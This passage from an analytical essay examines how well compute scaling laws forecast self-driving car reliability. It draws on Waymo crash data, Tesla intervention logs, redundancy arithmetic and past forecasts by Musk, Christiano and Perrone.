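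Minimising the worst case can increase the total number of failures. Suppose one model fails on one ordinary clip in a million and on every fallen rider, while another fails on 1.1 ordinary clips in a million but on only 1% of fallen riders. The first has the lower average failure rate. Scenario boosting would choose the second, which has about ten extra ordinary failures for each rider it spares. That is worthwhile if the extra failures are needless braking, but not if they injure people. The objective as written also doesn't allow for scenes in which no driver could avoid a crash, which would remain the worst case however long training went on. Somebody still has to weigh scenarios by how often they occur and how much harm they do.

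Meteor can also act only on failures it can describe in words. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua define a reproducible error as a scenario the agent can name, and they say the long tail can be listed with the right tools. But such a list doesn't show how many scenarios are missing from it.

Mobileye's posts don't give failure rates from before and after scenario boosting, on the road or in simulation. Waymo describes how it searches its fleet's driving for problems and retrains its models, but it doesn't say how much these methods have reduced failures. A convincing test would be to train two models with the same compute, one on random driving and one on selected scenes, and compare how often they crash in kinds of scenes that neither was trained on.

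### A better way to spend compute

Mobileye presents its method as a remedy for the slow returns from scale, but the method uses a great deal of compute to describe millions of hours of video, generate new scenes and retrain the model after each discovery. Selecting data therefore makes better use of compute but doesn't replace it.

How much data selection should change a forecast depends on which theory is right. Zou and colleagues' formulas imply that a developer can make the scaling curve steeper by thinning out common scenes. If selection raised the effective *β* from 1.25 to 1.5, each additional nine would require 1,000 times as much data instead of 100,000 times as much. On Liu and Gore's theory, selection would lower the curve once, but each later nine would still require the same multiple of data. In both cases, a forecast based on randomly collected driving data is probably too pessimistic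 for a developer who selects data well, at least for the failures they can find.

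## Separating the effect of compute from everything else

Data selection is one of many things a developer can improve while its training compute grows. If its cars then crash less, the reason may be the extra compute, but it could also be new sensors, easier streets, remote staff or luck. A forecaster who credits the whole improvement to compute will overestimate the exponent.

To check a scaling law against road records, an analyst needs a failure measure whose definition stays the same, such as injury crashes per million miles. The analyst plots each software version's failure rate against its training compute on logarithmic axes. If the failure rate has no floor above zero, the downward slope of the points is the scaling law's exponent. The analyst also has to find out what else changed between versions, which is harder.

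Suppose compute grows 25-fold over several versions and the failure rate halves. The scaling exponent appears to be 0.22, so another nine of reliability, meaning a tenfold drop in the failure rate, would take about 44,000 times the compute. If easier streets produced half of the gain in nines, the true exponent is 0.11, and another nine would take about 2 billion times the compute.

A developer's compute, data, sensors and engineering staff tend to grow together, so statistics can't do much to separate their effects when there are only a few versions to compare. A randomised trial could isolate the effect of compute. The operator would randomly assign an old or new model to cars in the same cities during the same months, and keep everything else the same. If the new model had ten times the training compute and the exponent was 0.25, each model would need to drive about 95 million miles for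 an 80% chance of detecting the difference in Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo's fleet could complete that trial in 11 months. If the exponent was 0.1, it would take nearly five years.

### Old miles and new miles at Waymo

Waymo has published the longest driverless crash record, so it is the natural place to try the check. Its safety hub reports running totals, which cover every mile since the service began. In Waymo's study of its first 57 million miles, its cars had 85% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. EVMagz gives 91% for the 96 million miles through June 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%* (2025) adds that injury crashes were 80% lower. Fortune (2026) gives the same two percentages for 127 million miles. Later figures come from the hub itself:

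| Data to | Driverless miles | Fewer serious crashes | Waymo's serious crashes, estimated | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 96 million | 91% | 2 | 80% |
| September 2025 | 127 million | 91% | 2 or 3 | 80% |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 92% | 3 | 82% |
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 94% | 3 | 82% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 3 | 82% |

The reduction in serious crashes rose from 85% to 95% in about a year and a half, a gain of nearly half a nine. Since December 2025, the percentage has risen only because the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers grew from 38 to 58, while the actual number stayed at three. The gain may therefore not be the kind of improvement a scaling law predicts, even though it looks like one.

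Subtracting the December totals from the June ones gives the record for the new miles. Over those 100.6 million miles, Waymo counted no serious crashes, while human drivers would have had about 20. That is a very good record, but it is weak evidence that the cars got better, because even if Waymo's serious-crash rate had never changed, there would be a 25% chance that all three of its serious crashes fell in the first 170.7 million miles. The evidence is not much stronger if the comparison starts from 57 million miles, when the count was about two. At a constant rate, there would be an 11% chance that at least two of the three crashes came that early.

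Late paperwork may also flatter the newest miles, because police reports on recent crashes have had less time to arrive.

### Injury crashes in the same four cities

Injury crashes are common enough for a better test. The files that researchers can download from the hub include the miles driven in each city and a list of the crashes (Waymo, 2025). The mileage file holds running totals, so researchers again have to subtract an earlier release from a later one to get the miles driven in between. The published rates are precise enough to calculate the number of crashes in each city.

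The December release covers Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. In those cities, Waymo's cars had 122 injury crashes over 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025 and another 54 over 92 million miles in the first half of 2026:

| City | Injury crashes per million miles, to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Fewer than human drivers, to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
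| Phoenix | 0.58 | 0.51 | 71% | 73% |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 0.48 | 90% | 91% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 0.82 | 64% | 67% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 0.39 | 80% | 88% |
| All four | 0.71 | 0.59 | 82% | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate fell by 18%, but human drivers would also have crashed less on the new miles, about 3.3 times per million miles instead of 3.9. In San Francisco, the human benchmark was nearly 30% lower for the new miles than for the old ones, probably because Waymo had expanded into quieter parts of the Bay Area. Most of the fall in Waymo's crash rate there therefore reflects where the cars drove.

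Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers improved a little in every city but not overall, because San Francisco, where the reduction is largest, accounted for less of the expected total. If the cars had kept their old percentage reduction in each city, they would have had 61 injury crashes on the new miles. They had 54, an improvement of about 11%, or 0.05 of a nine. Because these counts are small, the 95% interval runs from a 36% fall in crashes to a 22% rise.

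Even that comparison is approximate, because Waymo recalculates the human benchmark for the whole record with each release. In Phoenix, human drivers were expected to have about 9.5 serious crashes in both the March and June releases, although Waymo drove 11.6 million more miles there between the two. The new benchmark must have lowered the estimate for the earlier miles.

A short series of crash rates can easily mislead. By June 2025, according to Understanding AI, Waymo's cars had been in 34 crashes that set off an airbag over 96 million miles. The hub's later totals imply 14 over the next 75 million miles and 32 over the 101 million after that. The rate therefore fell from 0.35 per million miles to 0.19, then rose to 0.32. Anyone who fitted a curve at the end of 2025 would have found that the rate had almost halved, and might have credited a larger model.

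### What else changed at Waymo

Until June 2025, federal rules required companies to report every crash with any property damage. IIHS gives the example of a car scraping its undercarriage as it turned into a parking lot. Under the amended rules, a company can leave out a crash with no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage, unless only one vehicle was involved or its own vehicle struck something. Waymo expects fewer reports as a result and has stopped comparing its total for all crashes with a human benchmark. Using that total to measure failures would make Waymo's cars appear to improve in mid-2025 even if their driving had not changed.

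Both sets of rules require companies to report injury crashes and airbag crashes. But in October 2024, Waymo added injuries of unknown severity to its own definition of an injury crash and adjusted the human benchmark for location. Percentages from before that date aren't comparable with later ones.

Waymo (2026) says that it also unified its Bay Area service, began driving in more complex environments, including airports, and added Atlanta to the analysis. It presents the steady percentages as a strength because performance held up while conditions changed. This is fair, and it means that better software could have been offsetting harder driving. The lower human benchmark doesn't rule this out, since it measures how often people crash on a street, and an airport pick-up lane may be safe for people but confusing for software.

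The mix of cities had a smaller effect. Phoenix accounted for 48% of Waymo's miles through June 2025 but 34% a year later, while the share from Los Angeles, which has the highest injury-crash rate, grew from 17% to 25%. If the rate in each city had stayed the same, this shift and the addition of Atlanta would have raised the overall rate by about 4%.

Other drivers' mistakes seem to have caused more of Waymo's recent serious crashes than Waymo's own driving did. A reporter for Understanding AI read Waymo's accounts of 45 crashes between February and August 2025 that hurt somebody or set off an airbag. In 24 of them the Waymo wasn't moving, and in seven more another vehicle ran into the back of a moving Waymo. Driving mistakes contributed to 41 of the crashes, and 37 of those seemed mostly or entirely the fault of others. The remaining four were three sideswipes and a crash in Phoenix, where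 a Waymo braked for a cat and several cars ran into it and one another. Of the four crashes without a driving mistake, one happened when a wheel came off and three happened when a passenger opened a door into a passing bicycle or scooter.

If Waymo's software had driven perfectly and avoided the four doubtful crashes, the total would have fallen from 45 to 41, a gain of 0.04 of a nine. A better model might also avoid some crashes that other people cause. But if no model can prevent another vehicle from hitting a stationary car, the floor is 24 of the 45 crashes, or 53%, far above the 12% in the earlier rough estimate for injury crashes, and no model could gain more than 0.27 of a nine.

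The flat 82% is therefore poor evidence against scaling. The injury rate would barely have moved even if the software had become ten times less likely to make a dangerous mistake. Counting only crashes to which the software contributed would measure its failures better, but there are few of them, and somebody has to judge each one, usually from Waymo's own description. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* covers 78 more crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026. In one, an SUV driver tried to get around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. The SUV driver made the mistake, but a reader of the report still has to decide whether a better robotaxi would have been in a different position on the road.

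### The missing compute figures

Even with a perfect measure of failures, plotting them against compute would require knowing the training compute behind each software release. Neither Waymo's hub nor the company's account of its AI methods gives that figure for any release.

The compute figures needed to estimate an exponent from the road data don't exist, so assume that the models driving in the first half of 2026 used five times the training compute of those that drove the earlier miles. The adjusted 11% improvement would then give an exponent of 0.08, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.27. At the top of that interval, another nine would take about 5,000 times the compute. If the exponent were zero or negative, more compute would not help. Crashes caused by others dominate the count, so the software's own mistakes could be falling steeply even if this exponent is low.

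Waymo's record shows that its system is much safer than human drivers on these roads, but not why. It is therefore compatible with nearly every view of scaling that the simulated experiments left open.

### Tesla's versions and its owners' logs

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said in 2024 that version 12.5 of FSD, the company's supervised driving system, had about five times as many parameters as the version before it. In August 2025, ahead of version 14, he said that Tesla was training a model with about ten times as many parameters.

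Those multiples don't determine the increase in training compute either. A model with ten times the parameters needs about ten times the training compute if it sees the same amount of data, but 100 times if the data also grows tenfold. For the same improvement in reliability, the exponent relating reliability to compute would be twice as large in the first case as in the second. Version 12 also replaced much of the hand-written code for city driving with a neural network, so comparing it with version 11 doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

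To measure failures, many people use the FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteer owners log their drives and the times they took over. For each software version, it reports the average miles between *critical* interventions, which are those the driver thought necessary for safety. Interventions happen far more often than crashes, so a new version builds up a record within weeks. The tracker also includes mistakes that drivers catch in time, which Tesla's crash statistics miss.

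But the volunteers aren't a random sample of owners, and they don't drive on a random sample of roads. Suppose one version needs a critical intervention every 200 miles in cities and every 2,000 miles on motorways. If the volunteers drive half their miles on motorways, they average 364 miles between interventions. If the motorway share rises to 80%, the average becomes 714 miles with the same software. Someone who attributed that apparent doubling to a fivefold increase in compute would calculate an exponent of 0.43 and conclude that another nine of reliability takes only about 200 times the compute.

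Drivers' behaviour can change as well. A nervous owner may take over as soon as the car hesitates, while one who has come to trust it may wait. Enthusiasts often receive new versions first, and may choose difficult routes to test them or easy ones to show them off. Newer versions may also run mainly on cars with newer computers and cameras. Comparing the same owners on the same routes within one version would be much better than using the public average.

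Intervention rates are still useful for finding large changes. If owners on similar roads went from taking over every 100 miles to every 10,000, selection alone probably wouldn't explain the change. A twofold change is much harder to interpret. It's also much harder to estimate injury crashes from interventions, because the driver prevents most of the crashes needed to calculate the ratio between them.

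### Why disengagements misled people

California's regulator has collected a similar measure for about a decade. Companies that test automated cars with a safety driver must report each *disengagement*, meaning any time the system gives up control or the driver takes over for safety. Journalists used to rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

For 2019, the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles. Waymo reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,000. Baidu did better on this measure, but it drove less than a tenth as far, and nobody could tell whether the two companies drove on similar streets or told their drivers to take over in similar situations.

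Disengagement rates don't reliably track even one company's progress. Waymo reported one disengagement every 30,000 miles in California in 2020, but one every 8,000 miles in 2021, while it was expanding its testing in San Francisco. On a logarithmic plot, that is a drop of more than half a nine. Yet Waymo's training compute almost certainly hadn't fallen, and the company was getting closer to carrying passengers there without a driver.

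A company can improve its figure by testing on wide, empty roads or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer makes testing more dangerous.

### Nines from sensors, maps and easier roads

A developer can make a car more reliable without training a larger driving model. Waymo's account of its 200 million miles lists several ways to do this. One is to combine lidar, cameras and radar, so that when one kind of sensor works badly, another may still detect the obstacle. Radar, for example, can detect objects through heavy rain, fog or dust.

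The cars also carry detailed maps. If the map contains the lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, the onboard computer can use its processing time for what has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. In fog or at a complicated junction, the map supplies information that the sensors may miss. But the map can be out of date, so the car still has to detect when the street no longer matches it.

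Limiting the operating domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the car may drive, can add more reliability than either. Suppose 5% of miles, in snow and on unmapped rural roads, would produce 90% of a system's failures. An operator that refuses to drive those miles cuts its failures from 100 to about 10.5 over the same distance, a gain of nearly one nine of reliability with no improvement to the model.

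That gain disappears if the operator later adds the difficult miles back. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where the company says it has too few miles, and includes hardly any snow. If Waymo trains a better model and uses it to open a service in a snowy city, its average crash rate may stay the same or rise. The added compute would have expanded the conditions in which the cars can operate instead of adding another nine of reliability. To measure the effect of compute, an analyst should therefore compare crash rates over time on the same streets and in the same conditions.

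Remote assistance has a similar effect. Waymo says it has been part of the design from the start and is one reason the company has been able to grow safely. An independent audit found that Waymo's programme followed industry best practice.

Suppose a car would mishandle 100 situations over some distance. If it flags 90 of them and always gets a good answer from remote staff in time, only ten failures remain. That is a tenfold reduction, or one extra nine of reliability, without any change in how the car drives. But the software has to detect that it needs help while there is still time to get it. Remote staff can't help with a pedestrian whom the software has confidently classified as a shadow, or with a car that runs a red light half a second before impact. To separate the contribution of remote staff, one would need to know how often the cars ask for help and what they would have done without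 it.

### Waymo's checking layer

Waymo's "independent onboard validation layer", which checks each path before the car follows it, is itself an AI system. It tests the path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks it if it violates either or risks a collision.

Checking a path is often easier than finding one. A driving model has to predict what everyone will do and balance progress against caution to propose a good path through a busy junction. A checker can reject a path that runs through a parked van using only the van's position and the path itself. A checker can therefore catch some serious mistakes with much less learning than the driving model needs.

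If the sensors miss a pedestrian, a path through her may look clear to the checker as well. A checker that is too strict will reject safe paths and make the car brake for no reason, which is dangerous because many of Waymo's injury crashes involve someone hitting the car from behind. Waymo's account leaves out how often the layer blocks a path and how many of those paths would have ended in a crash.

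"Independent" here describes the structure of the system. It doesn't mean that failures of the driving model and the checker are statistically independent, and this difference greatly affects how many nines of reliability the system achieves.

### Two channels that fail together

Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting danger, and each misses one dangerous situation in 10,000. The car crashes only if both miss the same one. If their failures are independent, the chance of that is

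10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸

Two systems with four nines of reliability each have combined to give eight. Adding four nines to a single model with an exponent of 0.25 would take 10¹⁶ times the compute, so redundancy appears to need far less.

The calculation changes if some situations defeat both channels. Let *p* be the chance that one channel fails and *s* the share of its failures that the other channel always shares. If the rest are independent, then

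chance that both fail = *s* × *p* + ((1 − *s*) × *p*)²

With *p* at 10⁻⁴, the results are:

| Share of failures in common | Chance that both fail | Nines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 8.0 |
| 0.01% | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.7 |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.0 |
| 10% | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.0 |
| All | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 |

If one failure in 100 is common to both channels, the pair fails 100 times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict. Nearly all of the remaining risk then comes from the shared failures, so making each channel better at everything else would hardly reduce it.

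John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in a 1986 experiment. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a simplified missile-defence program. The students worked separately and produced 27 versions, which Knight and Leveson ran on a million test inputs. Six versions never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave the right answer more than 99.9% of the time.

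Two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, about ten times as often as they would have if their failures were independent. The students hadn't copied one another, but some inputs were harder to handle correctly, and different students made mistakes on them, sometimes for different reasons.

A person half hidden behind a van at night is hard for a camera to detect and may also return few lidar points. If a developer trains two networks on the same recordings and those contain no fallen motorcyclists, both networks may fail to detect one. Using different network designs doesn't eliminate such shared failures, just as using separate programmers didn't eliminate them in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

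The problem is probably smaller for sensors than the experiment suggests. The programs in the experiment all received the same inputs, whereas a camera and a radar rely on different physics. Darkness that blinds a camera has no effect on radar. A simple rule about stopping distances also differs more from a neural network than the students' programs differed from one another. The same tenfold excess can't be assumed for a car, but the developer needs evidence for whatever figure it uses, and that evidence is hard to get for the reasons Butler and Finelli gave.

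Adding a second channel can reduce failures far more than a larger training run, even if the two channels sometimes fail together. If the second channel fails in only 1% of the cases where the first does, the combined system fails one-hundredth as often, which adds two nines of reliability. If a single model's failure rate falls with compute at an exponent of 0.25, the same improvement would take 100 million times the compute.

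### How much credit compute deserves

Some of Waymo's advantage over human drivers would exist with almost any competent driving model, because the cars don't drink and Waymo designs them to obey speed limits. In the earlier estimate, removing drunk and speeding drivers from the US average improved the death rate by roughly 0.15 to 0.4 of a nine. If the effect on injury crashes is similar, it would account for a fifth to a half of Waymo's advantage of 0.75 of a nine. The rest comes from the trained driving model, sensors, maps, the checking layer, remote staff and the choice of streets, but the published data aren't enough to determine how much each contributes.

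Compute still mattered substantially. Without large trained networks, Waymo's cars couldn't recognise or predict other road users well enough to drive in San Francisco, however many sensors they carried. The driving experiments also give good reason to think that more compute improved those networks. But the road record can't show how much they improved with each tenfold increase in compute, which is the number needed for a forecast.

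A stronger reply from people who favour scale is that many of the "other" sources of reliability also depend on compute. Waymo describes its checking layer as an AI system that draws on reinforcement learning. It also updates its maps with AI, labels recordings automatically and uses its Critic to review millions of road miles a week and tens of billions in simulation. Each of these should improve as the company trains larger models. On this view, leaving out the checker and the simulator when measuring the effect of compute underestimates it.

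The two sides are measuring different quantities. The scaling experiments estimate how much failures fall when a developer trains the same driving model with more compute and changes nothing else. The other quantity is how much failures fall when a company has more compute and its engineers use it wherever it helps most. The second should be larger, and it is more relevant to a forecast of road safety. But it depends on what the engineers think of next, so a curve fitted to past versions is a less reliable guide to future ones.

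Using more compute for the checks also helps less if it makes the parts of the system more alike. A developer may find it cheapest to train one very large model and derive the driving model, the checker, the simulator and the Critic from it. All four would improve together. But if the large model had never learned that a person can lie in the road, the driving model might plan a path over them, the checker might approve it, the simulator might never simulate that situation, and the Critic might give the drive a good score.

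## How wide a forecast's range should be

A forecaster who starts from training compute and wants to end with road deaths has to make six assumptions on the way. Researchers have measured something about five of them, but always less than the forecast needs:

| Link | What researchers have measured | What the forecaster still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent | About 0.11 to 0.32 for simulated failures at Zoox | The developer's next models will improve at a similar rate |
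| Floor | Waymo's simulated failures fit a curve with a floor | How much of the floor consists of crashes |
| Shape of the curve at higher compute | Just over two orders of magnitude at Waymo | The same formula holds far beyond that |
| Step from simulated failures to crashes | Nothing that developers have published | Both fall at the same rate |
| New cities and changing traffic | Crash rates in cities that already have a service | Rates elsewhere, and how other drivers will adapt |
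| Growth of compute | Fivefold a year for frontier language models | Driving models will keep the same pace |

A developer could replace several of these assumptions with measurements. It can test the shape of the curve by predicting how many failures the system will have after a training run ten times larger, then doing the run. It can estimate the floor by checking which of the remaining failures a perfect driver would have avoided. To test the step from simulation to the road, it can compare events that are frequent enough to count in both, such as hard braking, across several releases. It would still have to assume that serious crashes change in the same proportion as these events.

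Nobody can measure a crash rate in a city before the cars drive there. Across Waymo's current areas, the injury-crash rate ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 per million miles, a difference of 0.2 of a nine. Snow or rural roads could make a much larger difference. Traffic may also change as robotaxis become common. If drivers learn that robotaxis always give way, more drivers may cut in front of them.

Growth rates often fall as quantities get larger. Tesla owners' yearly mileage with the supervised self-driving system grew about eightfold in 2023, 3.4-fold in 2024 and 1.9-fold in 2025, according to figures in Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026). Extending the 2023 growth rate for two years would have given a forecast of about 43 billion miles for 2025, ten times the actual 4.25 billion.

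### A worked forecast

Suppose a developer wants its cars to have a thousandth of the human rate of serious crashes, and asks how long growth in compute will take to get there. Every input is an assumption:

- The cars start 1.3 nines better than human drivers. This is Waymo's figure for serious crashes, and its 95% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.0.
- The target is three nines better than human drivers, which leaves a gap of 1.7 nines, or a 50-fold cut.
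- The exponent lies between 0.1 and 0.5.
- There is no floor, and the power law holds at any amount of compute.
- Crashes on the road fall as fast as failures in simulation.
- The cars keep to the same kinds of street and weather.
- Compute grows fivefold a year, and training data and onboard computers keep up with it.

By the conversion formula, the developer needs 10^(1.7/*b*) times today's compute. The last column of the table shows how much training data this would take, assuming that data starts at the 5.6 million miles Baniodeh and colleagues used at Waymo and grows as compute^0.44, the best rate they found.

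| Exponent | Compute multiple | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Miles of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10¹⁷ | 24 | 43 | 170 trillion |
| 0.2 | 320 million | 12 | 21 | 31 billion |
| 0.25 | 6.3 million | 10 | 17 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.3 | 460,000 | 8 | 14 | 1.7 billion |
| 0.5 | 2,500 | 5 | 9 | 175 million |

The exponent of 0.1 in the table's first row requires 170 trillion miles of data, which all the vehicles in the United States would take about 50 years to drive. A forecaster who believes in that exponent should therefore expect this route to fail, not to succeed in 24 years. At 0.25 the requirement is large but conceivable, since Tesla's owners have driven well over 5.5 billion miles with the supervised system. However, Baniodeh and colleagues trained only on miles driven by Waymo's safety drivers, not by the software. The best model size would also grow about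 19,000-fold, far beyond what a car could run without distillation.

### Which input moves the answer most

To compare the inputs, take an exponent of 0.25 as the central case, which gives 9.7 years at fivefold growth, and change one input at a time:

| Input | Favourable value | Years | Unfavourable value | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent | 0.5 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 24 |
| Nines gained on the road per nine gained in simulation | 2 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 19 |
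| Starting lead over human drivers | 2.0 nines | 5.7 | 0.8 nines | 13 |
| Yearly growth in compute | 5× | 9.7 | 2.5× | 17 |

Of the four inputs, the exponent has the largest effect. The wait would be 1.4 years with all four at their favourable values and 110 years with all four at their unfavourable values.

Both extremes are unlikely, because all four inputs would have to err in the same direction. A forecaster can allow for this by treating each range as a 90% interval on a logarithmic scale and assuming the inputs vary independently. The squares of the interval widths then add up to the square of the combined width. This gives a middle estimate of about 13 years and a 90% interval of about 4 to 40 years. The exponent accounts for nearly half of the variance, and the step from simulation to the road for about a third. Better figures for the growth of compute would hardly narrow the range,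 although compute is the input forecasters usually know most about.

The choice of target affects the forecast even more than the exponent does. If self-driving cars only have to match human drivers, they already exceed the target by an estimated 1.3 nines, a factor of about 20, and need no further compute. If that estimate is right, they also meet a target of ten times safer than human drivers. Reaching 100 times safer would take four years in the central case. Two forecasters who agree about every property of the technology can therefore disagree about whether the cars are reliable enough now or will be in ten years, because they chose different targets.

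It is still uncertain whether the result for the human-level target also holds for deaths and in other places. More driving, rather than a larger training run, would settle this.

### What a floor does to the forecast

If more compute can't prevent some share of today's serious crashes, that floor can delay any of these dates or put the target out of reach. The target is a 50-fold cut, which leaves 2% of today's number. With a floor of 1%, the central case lengthens from 9.7 years to 11. With a floor of 2%, the developer will never reach the target, whatever the exponent.

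Two percent of Waymo's rate of three serious crashes in 271 million miles is about one crash per 4.5 billion miles. Other road users almost certainly cause unavoidable serious crashes more often than that. The crash involving the fleeing driver in San Francisco may be one of the three. If it is, and no driving model could have prevented it, more compute could cut the present rate to a third at best, a gain of about half a nine.

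A target of three nines therefore makes sense only for crashes that the automated car causes. But the starting lead of 1.3 nines covers all serious crashes, whoever caused them, so the forecaster can't change the target without recalculating the crash rates of both Waymo and human drivers.

The interval of 4 to 40 years assumes that no floor makes the target unreachable, so a forecaster should state the chance of such a floor separately. If that chance is 40%, the chance of reaching the target within 13 years drops from about 50% to 30%.

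### Musk's dates and his 10 billion miles

Elon Musk has been giving dates for driverless Teslas for more than a decade, and at least three have passed without the promised result. In December 2015 he expected complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he said he was very confident that Tesla would have robotaxis the next year, and spoke of more than a million of them. In July 2025, according to Clubic's *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (2026), he promised investors unsupervised driving in customers' own cars, in some areas, by the end of that year.

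Musk knew that a good demonstration isn't enough. In May 2017 he said that nobody could sleep comfortably at the wheel of a car that worked 99.9% of the time, because it might still crash one time in a thousand. In the same answer he predicted that in about two years drivers would be able to sleep at the wheel. He gave no failure rate for the cars of the time, so nobody could check whether two years was enough to make them that reliable.

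In January 2026 he based a forecast on the amount of training data instead. In reply to a post about Nvidia's plans for self-driving cars, he wrote that a system would need to train on about 10 billion miles of driving before it could drive safely without supervision. He added that reality has a "super long tail of complexity". CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training* (2026) interprets this as a claim that Nvidia was years behind. The number favored Tesla, whose customers had already driven most of that distance.

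Musk's new figure was also higher than his earlier one. The enthusiast site TeslaMagz notes that he had for years named about 6 billion miles as the hurdle for broad regulatory approval. Tesla had logged nearly that distance by the end of September 2025 and more than 7 billion miles by the time he named the new figure. The earlier figure was for regulatory approval and the new one was for safety, so Musk didn't strictly contradict himself, but the threshold people were watching rose as the fleet reached it.

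Tesla passed 10 billion miles in May 2026, with Carscoops putting the total at 10.03 billion, including more than 3.7 billion in cities, and growth at about 29 million miles a day. Tesla did not then release an unsupervised version to owners. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab gets a for sale date at last* (2026) reports that Ashok Elluswamy gave a new date, the second quarter of 2027, on Tesla's October earnings call. According to UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* (2026), owners will be able to use their cars unsupervised only by adding them to Tesla's own network, in zones where its robotaxis already operate. Those zones cover parts of six metropolitan areas, and the cars mostly avoid highways there.

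Whether Musk's January forecast was wrong depends on what he meant. If he meant that 10 billion miles would be enough, the forecast has failed so far. If he meant only that nobody could do it with less, Tesla's own robotaxis are a counterexample, since they began driving without anyone responsible on board that same month, though only in small areas. Fox Business reported that they had covered 380,000 miles by July, and they reached nearly 2 million by the end of September. Waymo is a stronger counterexample. It opened its driverless service in 2020, and by Kothari's account it took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and about one more year to drive the next 10 million. Waymo used better sensors, detailed maps and a small operating domain, so the mileage a developer needs depends on what else the car has and where it drives.

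A scaling law also gives no reason to expect a threshold at any particular mileage. Going from 6 billion to 10 billion miles would cut failures by 5% at a data exponent of 0.1 and by 17% at 0.366. If that increase made the system safe enough, its failure rate at 6 billion miles must already have been within about a fifth of the target.

A commenter on Electrek made a much simpler forecast soon after Musk's post. The commenter pointed out that Musk's dates are usually wrong by years, allowed time for training, testing and regulators, and concluded that safe unsupervised driving was probably at least another year away. That forecast has been right so far for customers' cars.

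### Christiano's lost bets

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano attached probabilities to his forecasts, which makes them easier to judge. In *self driving car bets* (2023), he describes betting at even odds in early 2016 that the public would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten US cities by July 2023. Nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed, so he made about a dozen such bets, and he lost them. The first service that might have counted, in Phoenix, opened in 2022.

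He had put the probability at 60%. He reasoned that seven years is a long time and that people are too confident when they judge a technology by its current limitations. The three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars thought even 50% was crazy. By 2018 he had lowered his estimate to below 50%.

Looking back, Christiano thinks he should have said 30% to 40%. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours learning about the field, and he now gives more weight to experts, who often know about obstacles they can't easily put into words. He also underestimated the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough", which he says is much larger than academic benchmarks suggest. But he argues that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, because the technology and the rules were mature enough by 2023 that the timing depended on chance events such as the pandemic.

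A lost bet at 60% isn't strong evidence of bad judgement, and a dozen bets on the same event provide only one result. Readers of the post disagreed about the count because another company, Cruise, was running services in several cities. Some of these had waiting lists or ran only at night. A forecaster has to settle such details before the date arrives.

In the comments, Christiano gave a new median of two and a half years, or early 2026, for services in ten of the 50 largest US cities. By November 2026, Waymo and Tesla together were carrying passengers without a driver in parts of about ten of those cities, so the new forecast was off by less than a year if small zones count. He also gave a median of three and a half years for a stricter condition, that the services cover more than half of the commutes in each city. Tesla's zones are probably too small to meet it.

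### A timeline built from formulas

Explicit mathematics doesn't make a forecast less sensitive to its inputs. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (Perrone, 2024) models when cars will be able to drive anywhere in all conditions. Its author runs Perrone Robotics, which makes self-driving systems.

One half of the model concerns onboard compute. A car that exhaustively plans around 60 moving road users needs about 2⁶⁰, or 10¹⁸, operations per plan. At ten plans a second, that is 10¹⁹ operations a second. Shortcuts, such as approximating the behavior of distant vehicles, reduce this a thousandfold to 10¹⁶. Car computers managed about 10¹³ in 2024, a thousandth of that reduced figure. If their speed doubles every two and a half years, they will take 25 years to reach 10¹⁶.

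The 25-year wait depends almost entirely on the assumption of 60 road users. The same paper calculates the computing demand for 50, which is 10¹⁶ before the shortcuts and so 10¹³ after them. Cars already had that much computing power in 2024, so assuming ten fewer road users eliminates the wait. Cars also don't plan this way, because a trained network learns which movements are likely and never searches all the combinations.

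The other half uses a reliability growth model with the same form as a scaling law, but with test miles in place of compute:

deaths per mile = *α* × miles^(−*β*) × *s*

Here *α* sets the initial failure rate, *β* is the exponent and *s* is the number of deaths per fatal failure. With *α* at 0.01, *s* at 2 and a target of one death per 100 million miles, Perrone finds that developers would have to drive 4 trillion miles if *β* is 0.5 and about 10²¹ miles if it is 0.3. All US traffic combined would take about 14 months to cover 4 trillion miles and 300 million years to cover 10²¹.

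Waymo's record can be used to check the formula. With *β* at 0.5, the formula predicts about 120 deaths per 100 million miles after 271 million miles of driving. Waymo's two known fatal crashes put the upper limit for its cars at 2.3 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so the prediction is about 50 times too high. If *α* is 0.0001, which the paper also mentions as a possible value, the formula predicts 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which fits Waymo's record, and the distance needed falls from 4 trillion miles to 400 million.

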